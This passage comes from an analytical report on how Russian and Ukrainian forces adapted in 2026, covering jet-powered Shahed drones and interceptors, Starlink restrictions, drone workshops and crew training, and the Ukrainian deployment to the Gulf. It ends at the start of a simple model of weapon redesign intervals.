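The share of jets getting through fell from 45% in September to 23% in the last full week of November, halving in about ten weeks. Excalibur's hit rate in the Ukrainian study fell at a similar pace, halving every 2.2 months. The comparison is rough, because a jet that gets through may still miss its target, and Russia may have changed its jets or tactics during those weeks.

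For new hardware, the cycle took most of a year. Russia took about four months to go from finishing production preparations to using the hardware in combat. Ukraine was field-testing four counters about three months later, and needed roughly another three months to raise its interception rate to nearly 80%. Designing the hardware was fairly quick compared with producing it in numbers and getting it to crews.

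### What the jets cost each side

Russia had to launch fewer drones in order to use faster ones. Its monthly launches fell from 7,503 in May to under 6,000 in June, under 5,000 in July and 4,943 in August. Kyle Glen, a researcher at the Centre for Information Resilience, told the Kyiv Independent that launches fell because jets are more expensive and complex to build. A Geran-4 costs over $100,000, about twice as much as a Geran-2, and has a range of only about 450 km.

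The fall may have had other causes too. Harasym and colleagues link it to the success of Ukraine's interceptors in the spring, which would have given Russia less reason to launch propeller drones. Ukrainian attacks on drone factories had reduced Russian launches in 2025 and may have done so again. The fall was temporary, and by Owl Insight's count launches were back up to about 6,000 in October and 6,421 in November.

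At twice the price, a jet is worth building if it is at least twice as likely to get through. In August it was four to eight times as likely. In the last full week of November, 23% of jets got through compared with 9% of other drones, so a jet was still about two and a half times as likely. To cancel that advantage, Ukraine would have to stop 82% of jets if it keeps stopping 91% of the other drones, or 90% of jets if it stops 95% of the others. This comparison leaves out the value of hitting a target before people can take shelter, and the 91% includes cheap decoys that defenders may sometimes ignore.

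Jet drones also pushed Ukraine back toward expensive weapons. Drapatyi said F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of all jet drones, and Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for the F-16s. If he meant 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine stops, F-16s shot down about 800 in November. The higher interception rate therefore does not show that cheap interceptors have caught up with jet drones. Pilots can save missiles by using the F-16's cannon. Katola lists the cannon among six methods, which also include a laser that is not yet ready for mass production.

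Aircraft also face new risks, because Russia has put air-to-air missiles on some of its drones, according to Kyiv Post. Ukraine has fitted Mi-8 helicopters to carry up to 12 interceptor drones each, which lets crews attack from farther away.

Cheap interceptors would still save Ukraine a lot of money if they worked well against jet-powered drones. The engineer who spoke to the Kyiv Independent said his team's faster prototypes cost little more than its current models. Even if they cost $5,000 each and only one in four hit, destroying a jet would cost $20,000, about a fifth of the jet's price.

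Russia is already changing its drones again. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, reported in November that its newest jet might reach 1,000 km/h, and quoted a Ukrainian lawmaker who said that missiles would have to be part of the answer. ISW has also warned that jets may be able to make their final approach silently and slip past some of Ukraine's microphones (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*). On the first nights of December, Ukraine was still stopping a smaller share of jets than of other drones. In one of those raids, 52 of the 77 drones were jets (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*).

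## Satellite internet and remote software changes

In October 2026, some Ukrainian interceptor crews lost contact with their drones although Russia was not jamming them. The drones used an American satellite internet service, which had begun to disconnect anything flying faster than about 160 km/h, a speed that even a propeller-driven Shahed can exceed. Eight months earlier, the same service had shut out Russian troops. In both cases, a software change made far from the front affected a whole fleet at once.

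### Why drones and command posts use Starlink

Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, which connects small portable terminals to the internet through more than 10,000 satellites. A terminal's antenna points at the sky and receives little from other directions, so a jammer on the ground has trouble drowning out the signal. A drone's pilot can also be hundreds of kilometers away, because hills and the curve of the earth don't block a link that goes through a satellite. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reports that Ukraine uses Starlink to fly long-range attack drones over occupied territory and to fly large hexacopters that carry supplies to the front. Command posts use it to watch live drone video, correct artillery fire and guide small groups of soldiers.

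Older satellite services are much worse for flying a drone because their satellites are farther away. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 36,000 km. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and down, so a pilot waits about half a second to see the result of a command. At 150 km/h, a drone flies about 20 m in that half second. Most Starlink satellites orbit below 600 km, which cuts the delay in space to less than a hundredth of a second.

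A terminal works only while the network accepts it. SpaceX can identify each terminal's account and must know its rough location to send it a signal, so it can set rules by account, place or speed. In *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, Averre (2026) contrasts terminals with tanks and artillery shells, which the seller can't switch off after delivery.

The US Department of Defense manages Starshield, the more secure military version of Starlink. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), Ukraine's access became public in December 2024, and Germany pays for a contract that runs until April 2027. The Insider's *No connection* estimated in early 2026 that Ukraine had about 200,000 Starlink terminals, of which only a few thousand used Starshield.

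### February 2026: Ukraine and SpaceX shut Russia out

Russian troops had been using smuggled satellite internet terminals since at least 2024, with accounts in the names of people in other countries. By late 2025 they were also putting terminals on drones. A special unit called Rubikon used these drones to hit targets 50 to 250 km behind the front, including moving vehicles on Ukraine's main supply road in western Donbas.

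On 25 January 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, reported that Russia was probably using Starlink on Shaheds too, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk says measures against Russia's use of Starlink appear to have worked* (2026). Two days later, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train and killed six people. By 31 January, terminals moving faster than 90 km/h were losing their signal.

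The speed limit did not affect terminals in trenches and command posts, so Ukraine's cabinet approved a "whitelist" of permitted terminals. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror* describes this as the only technical solution. Soldiers registered their terminals through the army's Delta system, and civilians went to public service centers. The defense minister announced the plan on 2 February, and the first list covered terminals submitted by the end of 3 February. Russian troops reported mass disruptions on 5 February, 11 days after Beskrestnov's report.

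Some Ukrainian users also lost service. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* reports problems in units that had not registered in time. New registrations took up to 48 hours to work, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*, and civilians queued at offices that Russian attacks had left without mains power. SpaceX could block terminals remotely, but people in Ukraine first had to identify which ones should stay connected.

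The clearest effect was on long-range drones. Rubikon had regularly posted videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear, but The Insider found none from the first weeks of February. A Ukrainian source told the outlet that Russian reconnaissance flights had dropped significantly and that command posts had trouble getting their video.

The effect on ground fighting is harder to judge. Beskrestnov said that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many places. Ukraine's military recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. But January and February averaged about 180 clashes a day, so that comparison starts from an unusually violent day. Ukraine also retook between 49 and 200 square kilometers in the south, after moving large forces there. At the same time, Russia captured Shakhove, a key town farther north, according to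 OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026). A Ukrainian soldier near Vovchansk told CEPA that he had seen no major change except that the Russians had become very active with fiber-optic drones.

Russian units fell back on radios and field telephones. On 9 February, four days after the cutoff, Beskrestnov reported that Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. These satellites are geostationary, and the terminals had other drawbacks too. Soldiers complained that wind and snow knocked the dish out of alignment, that they needed internet access to look up the setup code, and that in practice the connection was only fast enough to send a message. A large dish also shows the enemy where the command post is. In Reim's *Why Finding A Backup To Starlink In Ukraine Is So Difficult*, satellite-communications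 executive Ulf Sandberg said that Russian forces needed an hour and a half to find and fire on an antenna in 2022, and now apparently need about four minutes. Ukrainian gunners may be able to hit Russian antennas just as quickly.

Russia's Shaheds made more use of mesh modems, which pass a signal from drone to drone. Some Russians instead paid Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and one Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful cases. Ukrainian hackers exploited this demand with a fake registration service that collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

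Ukrainians estimated that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command. In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) expected inconvenience and slower coordination but no collapse, and the mixed reports from the front support that.

### October 2026: speed limits on Ukrainian drones

A speed limit remained in force after February, and Ukraine's military drones could exceed it only because they used special accounts. On the night of 14 October, those accounts began to lose their connections too, and Ukraine had received no warning. The link failed at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit. At least three units lost it at about 75 km/h, close to the limit Militarnyi reports for ordinary accounts, so their exemption may have stopped working.

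One army corps reported that the connection dropped for 10 to 20 seconds when drones flew at 110–120 km/h. A drone flies 300 to 670 m in that time with nobody steering it. Units canceled some missions.

The limits changed again within days. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports a threshold of 160 km/h on 14 October, 60–80 km/h the next day, and a higher one the day after. Militarnyi reports that the threshold returned to 160 km/h on 15 October. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the cap was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026). *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026) instead reports that SpaceX lifted the limits and reimposed them in November. Units' experiences may have differed, as they did on the first day.

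It is still unclear who made the decision. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, bases the claim in its title on two US officials and a Western one. At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which doesn't rule out someone else in the White House. Musk said only the US military or the president could limit Starshield. President Volodymyr Zelensky said SpaceX later told Kyiv that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but he did not believe it.

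According to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, Musk also said he had closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use the civilian service for lethal attacks, and by December he maintained that he had restricted only Starlink. On 2 December, Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reported that the US secretary of state had said Starshield was not yet operational in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished. That conflicts with the reports of a contract running to 2027. If the secretary is right, the drones may have been on ordinary Starlink with special permissions, which would fit Musk's account.

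*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites a senior Ukrainian officer who said that by late November the speed cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Another military source said the cap had caused extremely high losses on some strike missions and the cancellation of others. The affected drones included the FP-2, which can carry 200 kg of explosives.

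Zelensky also blamed the cap for successful jet-drone attacks on electrical substations. The cap would have hurt most where crews flew out over occupied land to meet the jets early. Ukraine's interception rate against jets still rose between September and November, though the cap may have slowed the improvement.

Starlink doesn't work inside Russia, so Ukraine's drones attacking refineries there use other links. Ukraine resumed these attacks on 15 October, the day after the restrictions began.

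Seven weeks after the first restrictions, Ukraine had workarounds but no full replacement. A week into the slowdown, Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, was rethinking its plans for interceptors launched from aircraft, according to *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine's Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors* (Vivdych, 2026). Axe quotes a November post saying that Ukraine appeared to have adopted an Israeli satellite system for drones that strike refineries.

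The main European alternative is OneWeb, which has more than 600 satellites. Its terminals cost up to $10,000, and even the backpack version weighs about 9 kg, far too much for a small interceptor. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², is not due to launch its first satellites until 2029. Eighteen months before the October restrictions, Lapaiev (2025) warned in *Ukraine Prioritizes Developing National Satellite Communications System* of a critical need to move away from Starlink. The Insider, citing Reuters' sources, reported that Musk had also ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 offensive in the Kherson region.

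### Software changes and new parts

| Change | Work required | Time |
|---|---|---|
| October speed cap | New rules on the network | Overnight |
| Whitelist | Registering permitted terminals and blocking the rest | Three days from announcement to cutoff |
| Yamal and Express terminals | Delivering existing equipment to the front | Four days until mass deliveries began |
| Upgraded GLSDB bomb | New parts and test firings | Most of a year |
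| Interceptors for jet drones | New airframes and motors, then mass production | About three months to field tests, with mass production still to come |
| IRIS² | Building and launching satellites | First launches in 2029 |

The software changes were fast because they required almost no production or distribution, the steps that delayed fiber-optic drones and jet interceptors. They were also easy to reverse, as the changing speed limits showed.

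The table somewhat overstates the speed of software changes because it leaves out the time before anyone decided to act. Reports of Russian troops using Starlink had circulated since 2024, but Ukraine and SpaceX cut off the troops' access only after the terminals began to appear on long-range drones. The whole cycle took about two years, and software shortened the last part of it.

A force that loses a service can seldom recover as quickly as it lost access. Neither Russia in February nor Ukraine in October could change SpaceX's rules, so both had to look for other equipment. Russia had a poor substitute within days, but a good one takes months or years.

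### When a whole fleet shares one service

Suppose a satellite service fails on one night in ten. If 100 drones use 100 separate services that fail independently, about ten drones lose their link on a typical night, and a commander can plan for that. If all 100 share one service, the average loss is still ten a night, but every drone loses its link on one night in ten and none do on the others. An enemy who knows when the service will fail can attack that night.

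Identical software carries the same risk even without an outside supplier. If a remote update to Zvook's acoustic sensors introduced a blind spot, every sensor would have it, and a drone that evaded one could evade the others. Uniform equipment makes a fleet quick to update, so an army can't easily get that speed without the risk. The same would be true of an AI that ran its machines on one shared system.

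Using several links reduces the danger. If half the drones in the example used a second service that failed just as often but independently, all 100 would lose their link on only one night in a hundred, although half would lose it on another 18. If every drone carried equipment for both services, none would lose its link on those 18 nights. But each drone would be heavier and more expensive, and its crew would have to learn and maintain two systems.

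Ground links take even more work. A Ukrainian drone pilot told CEPA that Russian crews without Starlink often use a modem and a chain of relay stations about 2 km apart. A 20 km link, which Starlink can provide with one terminal at each end, would need ten such hops. If each hop worked 95% of the time, the whole chain would work only about 60% of the time. Soldiers would also have to place, power, hide and repair every station.

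Backups also help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the main system. OneWeb is preparing to launch its next 32 satellites on a SpaceX rocket. A SpaceX rocket also carried the first satellite of Ukraine's planned national network into orbit on 1 October, two weeks before the restrictions began.

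## The people who repair, reprogram and redesign drones

A Ukrainian drone battalion typically has its own workshop, where ten to twelve soldiers repair drones and modify them to get around new Russian jamming. Companies, charities and training schools also help improve the drones. Well over 100,000 people serve in the Ukrainian and Russian drone forces, but the published totals combine pilots, repairers and designers, so they don't show how many people redesign drones.

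### Inside a battalion workshop

The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, describes these workshops from interviews with Ukrainian marines in January 2025. Many of the staff are skilled engineers or technicians, and much of the work is repair rather than redesign. They find faults, repair damaged drones, assemble and test batteries, print spare parts, and fit new antennas. They also change the drones' software, for example to make a drone harder to detect. Other specialists handle the explosives.

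When a Russian jammer starts blocking a frequency, the pilots tell the workshop, and the unit often changes its frequency or tactics within hours. It can only move that fast if it has suitable equipment at hand, and the change reaches one unit rather than the whole army. If replacing a radio takes half an hour, ten technicians working ten-hour days can refit 200 drones a day. At that rate, refitting the 200,000 drones that Ukraine used in a typical month of 2025 would take about 33 such workshops a full month. Factories therefore have to make any change that every unit needs.

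### Who is in a crew

An interceptor crew has at least two people. Vorobiov, the air-defense officer on the CSIS panel, said that near the trenches one soldier flies while a second pilot watches the same video and may spot the target first. Crews that hunt larger reconnaissance drones and Shaheds add a radar operator, and often a fourth person who handles only the explosives, because a tired pilot doing both jobs could make a fatal mistake. Vorobiov prefers to keep crews together because members learn each other's strengths and weaknesses.

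These crews depend on a much larger organization. Vorobiov's corps has about 50,000 people, of whom about 5,000 work in air defense. Those 5,000 destroyed up to 9,000 drones in seven months, or about one a month for every four people. Only about 700 of the drones were Shaheds or similar long-range drones and decoys. Vorobiov described interception as the last step in round-the-clock work with sensors and command systems.

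### From a missed interception to a better drone

Near Kharkiv, a crew from Ukraine's 127th Brigade tests and adjusts its interceptors while it waits for Shahed drones. If an interceptor misses, the pilot can land it, repair it and launch it again. At about $2,200 each, the interceptors are cheap enough to throw away, but the crew has few of them and looks for weaknesses in the ones that come back. *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains how the crew's findings reach a manufacturer.

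About two years earlier, the captain in charge of the brigade's interceptors had tried to stop reconnaissance drones with shoulder-fired missiles, but the drones could evade them. A pilot in the captain's unit then brought one down with another drone. Shaheds were faster and tougher, so the captain moved to the 127th Brigade and began working with a local company. Together they developed the Skystriker, a winged interceptor that can stay in the air longer than those based on FPV drones. The soldiers test it in real conditions, and the company uses their reports of what went wrong to improve it.

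Larger manufacturers handle such reports more formally. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a study for the London School of Economics, draws on interviews with Ukrainian trainers and drone makers. It found that the best companies run a call center day and night. Its staff advise crews during combat, then classify each problem, which is a large part of diagnosing it, and send it to the design, production or training team. One foreign manufacturer puts all its employees in Ukraine through five weeks of drone training alongside recruits so that they understand how soldiers use the product.

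Volunteers often introduce units and companies to each other. In summer 2024 Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity, began a project to help units that had already hit aircraft with FPV drones. Taras Tymochko, who leads it, told the Associated Press that some people had expected Russia to make interceptors useless within a month.

Some senior officers also doubted the idea. Vorobiov recalled that air-defense chiefs from ten or eleven corps, most of them colonels, met in about spring 2025. The officer in charge asked who believed that interceptor drones could stop Shaheds, and Vorobiov said he was the only one who did. By then, Ukrainian crews had spent a year destroying slower Russian drones with interceptors.

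### How many people work on drones

| Group | Size | Date | Who or what it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces | 15,000, with a plan for 30,000 | October 2025 | Pilots, maintenance crews and support staff |
| Russia's drone troops | 86,000 | Start of 2026 | Everyone in drone crews and units |
| Russia's drone troops | 114,000, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year | 1 May 2026 | Everyone in drone crews and units |
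| Air defense in one Ukrainian corps | About 5,000 | April 2026 | Everyone involved, including users of guns and missiles |
| One battalion workshop | 10–12 | January 2025 | People who repair, test and modify drones |
| Ukrainian charities that train drone crews | More than 30 organizations | 2025 | Instructors and other staff, with no published headcount |

The Ukrainian figures in the first row come from Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia*, and the Russian ones from The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Both sets originate with Robert Brovdi, who took command of the Unmanned Systems Forces in June 2025. He is well placed to know the Ukrainian numbers but has to estimate the Russian ones, and a high estimate would support the case for recruiting more Ukrainians.

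The two totals aren't comparable because Brovdi's Russian figure covers drone troops in general, while the Unmanned Systems Forces are one branch of Ukraine's military, and most Ukrainian brigades have their own drone crews. Russia added about 7,000 drone troops a month in early 2026 and would need to keep up roughly that pace to reach its target.

Ukraine's branch seems to have grown more slowly than planned. It made up about 2% of the armed forces in October 2025 and was supposed to reach 5%, but Radio Svoboda put its share at 2.5% in June 2026. In September, *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) reported that the branch was forming its second new brigade of the year. In October the Ground Forces created their own drone directorate to handle recruitment, training and development, according to Texty.

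The number of people who redesign drones is much harder to estimate. Molloy counts more than 500 Ukrainian companies making FPV drones in 2025, up from seven drone makers in 2022. Matlack and Gill count more than 2,000 manufacturers and software companies, but they include companies that only hope to supply the military. Neither source gives the number of engineers, and the number of companies is little help in estimating it, because 500 companies would employ 1,000 designers if they had two each and 25,000 if they had 50 each.

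On the front line, the workshop makes up an estimated 2–4% of a drone battalion's soldiers, if the battalion has 300 to 500. The workshop spends part of its time on ordinary repairs, but counting pilots who help to modify their own drones would raise the share. Molloy reports that Ukraine now has separate military job categories for flying and supporting particular kinds of drones, but these don't show how many soldiers do both.

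Training figures don't settle the question either. Three large charities have trained more than 250,000 people since 2022 in subjects from flying to engineering and mission planning. That is more than eight times the planned size of the Unmanned Systems Forces. Many trainees serve in other branches, and the total may count some people more than once.

### How Russia organizes its drone forces

Russia relies more on central organizations. The best known is Rubikon, the unit that used satellite internet to attack Ukrainian supply roads. Its combat teams operate along the whole front and also intercept Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Brovdi says Russia is putting its drone forces under a deputy chief of the General Staff, and he expects central production of equipment to follow. He thinks some of the money will be stolen, but that Russia will still have more drones at the front.

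According to The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine has tended to develop new drone methods first, and Russia has then copied them on a larger scale. Fiber-optic drones are an important exception, since Russia fielded them in large numbers while Ukraine was still struggling to make the spools of fiber. The outlet also mentions reports that Rubikon's quality has declined as it has expanded. That would make sense if Russia can build drones faster than it can train people to the standard of the original teams.

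### Training takes as long as a change in tactics

A Ukrainian recruit spends 51 days in basic training and then about five weeks at a drone center. Recruits joining the 1st Azov Corps of the National Guard get another three to four weeks of specialized instruction, for a total of more than 15 weeks. They then follow an experienced crew at the front. The CSIS panelists estimated that tactics change about every four months, so a procedure taught at the start of training may be out of date by the time a recruit flies a mission.

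Training centers try to keep up by leaving about 30% of the course to the instructors, who are supposed to practice with experienced operators two or three days a month. Companies and charities also send their own instructors. Matlack and Gill argue that this kind of training should produce soldiers who can adapt to new equipment rather than experts in one machine.

Commanders are reluctant to spare people for training. Vorobiov built an air-defense school for the corps, well away from the fighting, and asked the brigades' training officers how many soldiers they would send. They said none, because soldiers who train at the front can work at the same time. Vorobiov admitted that he had given the same answer a year and a half earlier.

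Matlack and Gill cite a Russian plan to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030, about nine times the size of the drone force Russia wants by the end of 2026.

### How much a pilot's skill matters

Matlack and Gill report an estimate, not based on any measurement, that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot. They say the figure came up throughout their interviews, but the note supporting it cites only one interviewee, who works for a drone manufacturer. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming failures on pilots, and many also provide training.

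It's also unclear what the number means. Suppose half of a unit's drones work properly and its pilots hit the target with half of those, for an overall hit rate of 25%. Perfect drones would double that to 50%, and so would perfect pilots, so the hits can't be divided into a share due to the drones and a share due to the pilots. A better test would give identical drones to pilots with different amounts of training, assign missions at random and compare the results.

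Ukrainian drone units differ widely in how many Russian soldiers their crews kill. In *Ukraine's drone commander proposes universal Standard 10 formula for UAV crews* (Buderatskyi, 2026), Brovdi says the average attack-drone crew kills about three a month. The average is 15.2 in the Unmanned Systems Forces, 22.3 in the border guards' Phoenix unit and 30.6 in Madiar's Birds. Brovdi wants every crew to reach ten and says this would take no additional resources.

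Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Successful units earn points they can exchange for more drones and equipment, so a small early advantage can grow. Good units also attract better recruits, and some sectors of the front have more targets. Brovdi, who founded Madiar's Birds, is known for unusually strict record-keeping, so other units may leave more of their successes unrecorded.

Interceptor crews also vary in how often they succeed. War on the Rocks reports that practiced crews commonly stop a target in about half of their attempts or more. In February 2026, Ukrainian interceptors flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four missions. Less practiced crews probably account for some of the difference, but the mission count may also include flights that never found a target.

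### Ukrainian specialists in the Gulf

In March 2026 Ukraine sent drone specialists to the Middle East, where Iran was using Shaheds against US bases and Gulf states. An Iranian drone had killed six American service members in Kuwait on the second day of the war. President Trump said on 6 March that the United States didn't need Ukraine's help with drone defense. *201 Ukrainian drone experts now in Middle East helping counter Iranian attacks* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that eleven days later Ukraine had 201 experts in the region and that Washington was among the partners that had asked for them. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine sent three teams to Gulf states and other personnel to support US installations in Jordan. One Ukrainian corps has 25 times as many people in air defense as Ukraine sent, so the specialists could advise their hosts but not run the defense for them.

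Ukrainian officers were surprised by how Gulf crews used their air defenses. They told The Times that crews had fired up to eight Patriot missiles, at more than $3 million each, at a single target, according to *Eight Missile For One Drone?* (Khomenko, 2026). Some crews left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover. Radars had stayed in the same places for months, and three Shahed drones hit two of them, including one worth about $1 billion. The Moshe Dayan Center, an Israeli research center, estimates that the Gulf monarchies fired roughly 800 Patriot missiles in the first three days of the war, more than Ukraine had received in four years.

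The clearest change was at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, where Ukrainian officers trained American troops to use Sky Map, Ukrainian software that combines data from radars and other sensors and helps crews direct interceptors. The Citizen's *US turns to Ukrainian counter-drone tech after Iran attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, also describes continuing problems at the base. An attack on 27 March destroyed an American radar plane. During a test in April, an American-made Merops interceptor lost control and crashed into a toilet block. Without interception rates from before and after the Ukrainians arrived, it's impossible to measure how much they helped.

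Major Timur Khromaev, who advised forces in the United Arab Emirates, said that little can change in the first month of fighting. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainians in the Persian Gulf* (2026), he describes the work as mostly explaining how Ukraine organizes command, shares data and deploys drones in large numbers. The specialists also had to learn about local conditions. Humidity and sharp temperature changes affect radar, jamming and the drones themselves, and boat traffic complicates interceptions over the sea. Defenders on the coast have little depth, so they get fewer attempts at each drone than crews in Ukraine.

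Khromaev found Iran's drones much simpler than Russia's. Iran launched about 2,000 in the first four weeks, while Russia had once launched more than 1,300 in a day. The Gulf deployment is therefore better evidence of how people set up a drone defense than of how they redesign one against an enemy that keeps adapting.

Later deliveries of interceptors showed that the machines could do little without preparation. The United States rushed 13,000 Merops interceptors to the region, but the effort largely failed, according to UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Reportedly Ignored Calls to Use Ukrainian Interceptors*, which summarizes an investigation by The Atlantic. The host countries weren't ready to operate the interceptors and lacked the sensors to find incoming Shaheds. Either problem could have made the interceptors useless, so the case doesn't show how much trained crews alone would have achieved.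 A Pentagon spokesman rejected the claim that the US military had been unprepared.

The Emirates had a similar problem with interceptors from the Ukrainian company SkyFall. Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported in April that a critical shortage of operators and incomplete integration into existing defenses were holding back the first deliveries. Oleksandr Yarmak, a Ukrainian drone battalion commander with soldiers in the region, said that foreign partners wanted either to press a button or to pay somebody else to shoot down the Shaheds. He expected that if Ukraine simply sold them 10,000 to 100,000 drones, most would never take off.

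### Attacks on pilots and workshops

Drone pilots are valuable targets because an army can replace a drone much faster than an experienced pilot. Hunting Ukrainian operators is one of the main tasks of Rubikon's teams. Ukraine also attacks the equipment that Russian pilots depend on. Kyiv Post examined one day of strikes by the Unmanned Systems Forces in October 2025 and found that many targeted control antennas and other support equipment.

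Workshops are close to the front so that they can return drones quickly, but this puts them within range of Russian artillery and drones. Ukraine has responded by putting some of them in vans. The Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a paramilitary organization, developed a van with room for two technicians, 3D printers and soldering equipment. It costs about $36,000 and can work for up to two days without outside power. A battalion would need five or six of these vans for its whole workshop, at a total cost of about $180,000 to $216,000. Spreading technicians across several vans makes it harder for one strike to stop all repairs, but it may also make it harder for them to share tools and compare faults.

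Neither army publishes how many drone pilots and technicians it loses, so the effect of these losses on drone operations is hard to judge. They would at least increase the demand for training. For example, if a unit of 100 pilots loses three a month and each replacement needs four months of training, the unit must always have 12 recruits in training to keep its numbers steady. The replacements will still have less experience than the pilots they succeed.

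### One pilot, several drones

Automation can reduce the number of pilots a force needs. Lasar's Group, the National Guard drone unit, uses route-planning software that lets one pilot handle up to five heavy bomber drones. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that a target may be 35 to 60 km away, which means flying more than 25 minutes each way. The drones fly the route on their own, and the pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up the strike. If that takes five minutes per drone, five bombers need 25 minutes of pilot time, compared with more than four and a half hours if a separate pilot flew each one for the whole trip.

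The team as a whole shrinks by a smaller proportion, because people still have to prepare the bombers, change their batteries and load their munitions. If each of five bombers previously needed one pilot and three other people, going from five pilots to one reduces the team from 20 people to 16, or by a fifth.

Reconnaissance may offer larger savings. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering makes modules that let a small quadcopter fly to an observation point, stay for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the operator only turns the camera. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, said reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. Another company's software maps enemy jamming and places with poor radio reception so that pilots can avoid them. The maps also help with redesign, because a crew that knows where the jammers are can more easily tell why a drone failed.

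Whether automation is worth its price in attack drones depends on how many ordinary drones each automated one replaces. Chulyk estimated that an AI drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night drone that can lock onto a target. The AI drone would have to replace three to five of the cheaper drones to justify its price, or somewhat fewer if it also saves pilots. Sine Engineering, which sells the technology, says one can replace up to ten on difficult missions.

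Captain Max Maslii, an air-defense officer who spoke on the CSIS panel and used to manage a software company, expects AI to reduce the need for very experienced operators. This mostly saves labor in operating the drones. Engineers still have to maintain the automation, including retraining its recognition models when conditions change.

Some automation adds work. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade said that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. The robots also need human drivers on the cratered roads near the front. Those made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid drive themselves only across short stretches without a signal, and then the operator takes back control.

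## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all five contests, something that had worked well stopped working, and people had to change or replace it. Some fixes took hours, while others were still incomplete after almost two years.

| Case | What failed | Time to failure | Kind of fix | Time to fix | Who made it | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells | Satellite guidance | Hit rate halved about every 2.2 months | New guidance inside the shell | Unfinished after almost two years | US Army and its contractors | Ukraine could not alter the shell |
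| FPV drones | Radio links on common bands | Roughly a year or less | New bands, then fiber-optic cable | Hours for one unit to change frequency, but almost two years without enough cable drones | Unit technicians and drone makers | Making spools |
| Recognition software | Finding targets in new conditions | One season, in the acoustic test | New examples and training methods | A week to a month | Software companies, ministry staff and volunteers | Labeled data |
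| Interceptors against Shaheds | Interceptors too slow for jets | About three months after the Geran-4 entered combat | Faster interceptors, and fighter aircraft in the meantime | About six months to stop nearly 80% of jets | Interceptor makers and the air force | Mass production |
| Satellite internet | Links to drones and command posts | Overnight | Other satellites and ground links | Days for a poor substitute, with no full one after seven weeks | Other suppliers and front-line units | SpaceX set the rules |

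Armies recovered slowest when someone outside the army controlled the design. Ukraine could not modify the Excalibur shell, and neither army could change SpaceX's network. Crews that could alter their own drones had at least a partial fix within hours or weeks.

Adopting and producing a fix usually took longer than inventing it. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes a Russian developer, Aleksandr Barashkov, who saw the need for encrypted drone radios in 2023 and built one that worked well. By his own account, Russian procurement officials at first derided it. The army kept buying drones with poorly configured civilian radios, and Ukraine learned to spoof them.

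The enemy did not cause every failure. The October limits on Ukraine's satellite links came from the American side, and the acoustic models got worse mainly because the background noise changed. A machine force would therefore need some redesign even against an opponent who never adapted.

These cases probably also make weapons look more fragile than they are, because journalists and officials pay more attention to weapons that fail than to those that keep working. The air-dropped GBU-39 bomb, which hit its target nearly 90% of the time under the same Russian jamming, has received much less coverage than Excalibur.

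### How often a weapon needs redesigning

A simple model shows how much the pace of redesign matters. Suppose a weapon starts with success rate p and loses half its remaining effectiveness in every half-life h. Its makers fully redesign it at regular intervals of length T, which brings the rate back to p each time. At time t after a redesign, the rate is p × 2^(−t/h). Averaging this over the whole interval gives

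average success = p(1 − e^(−x)) ÷ x, where x = T ln 2 ÷ h

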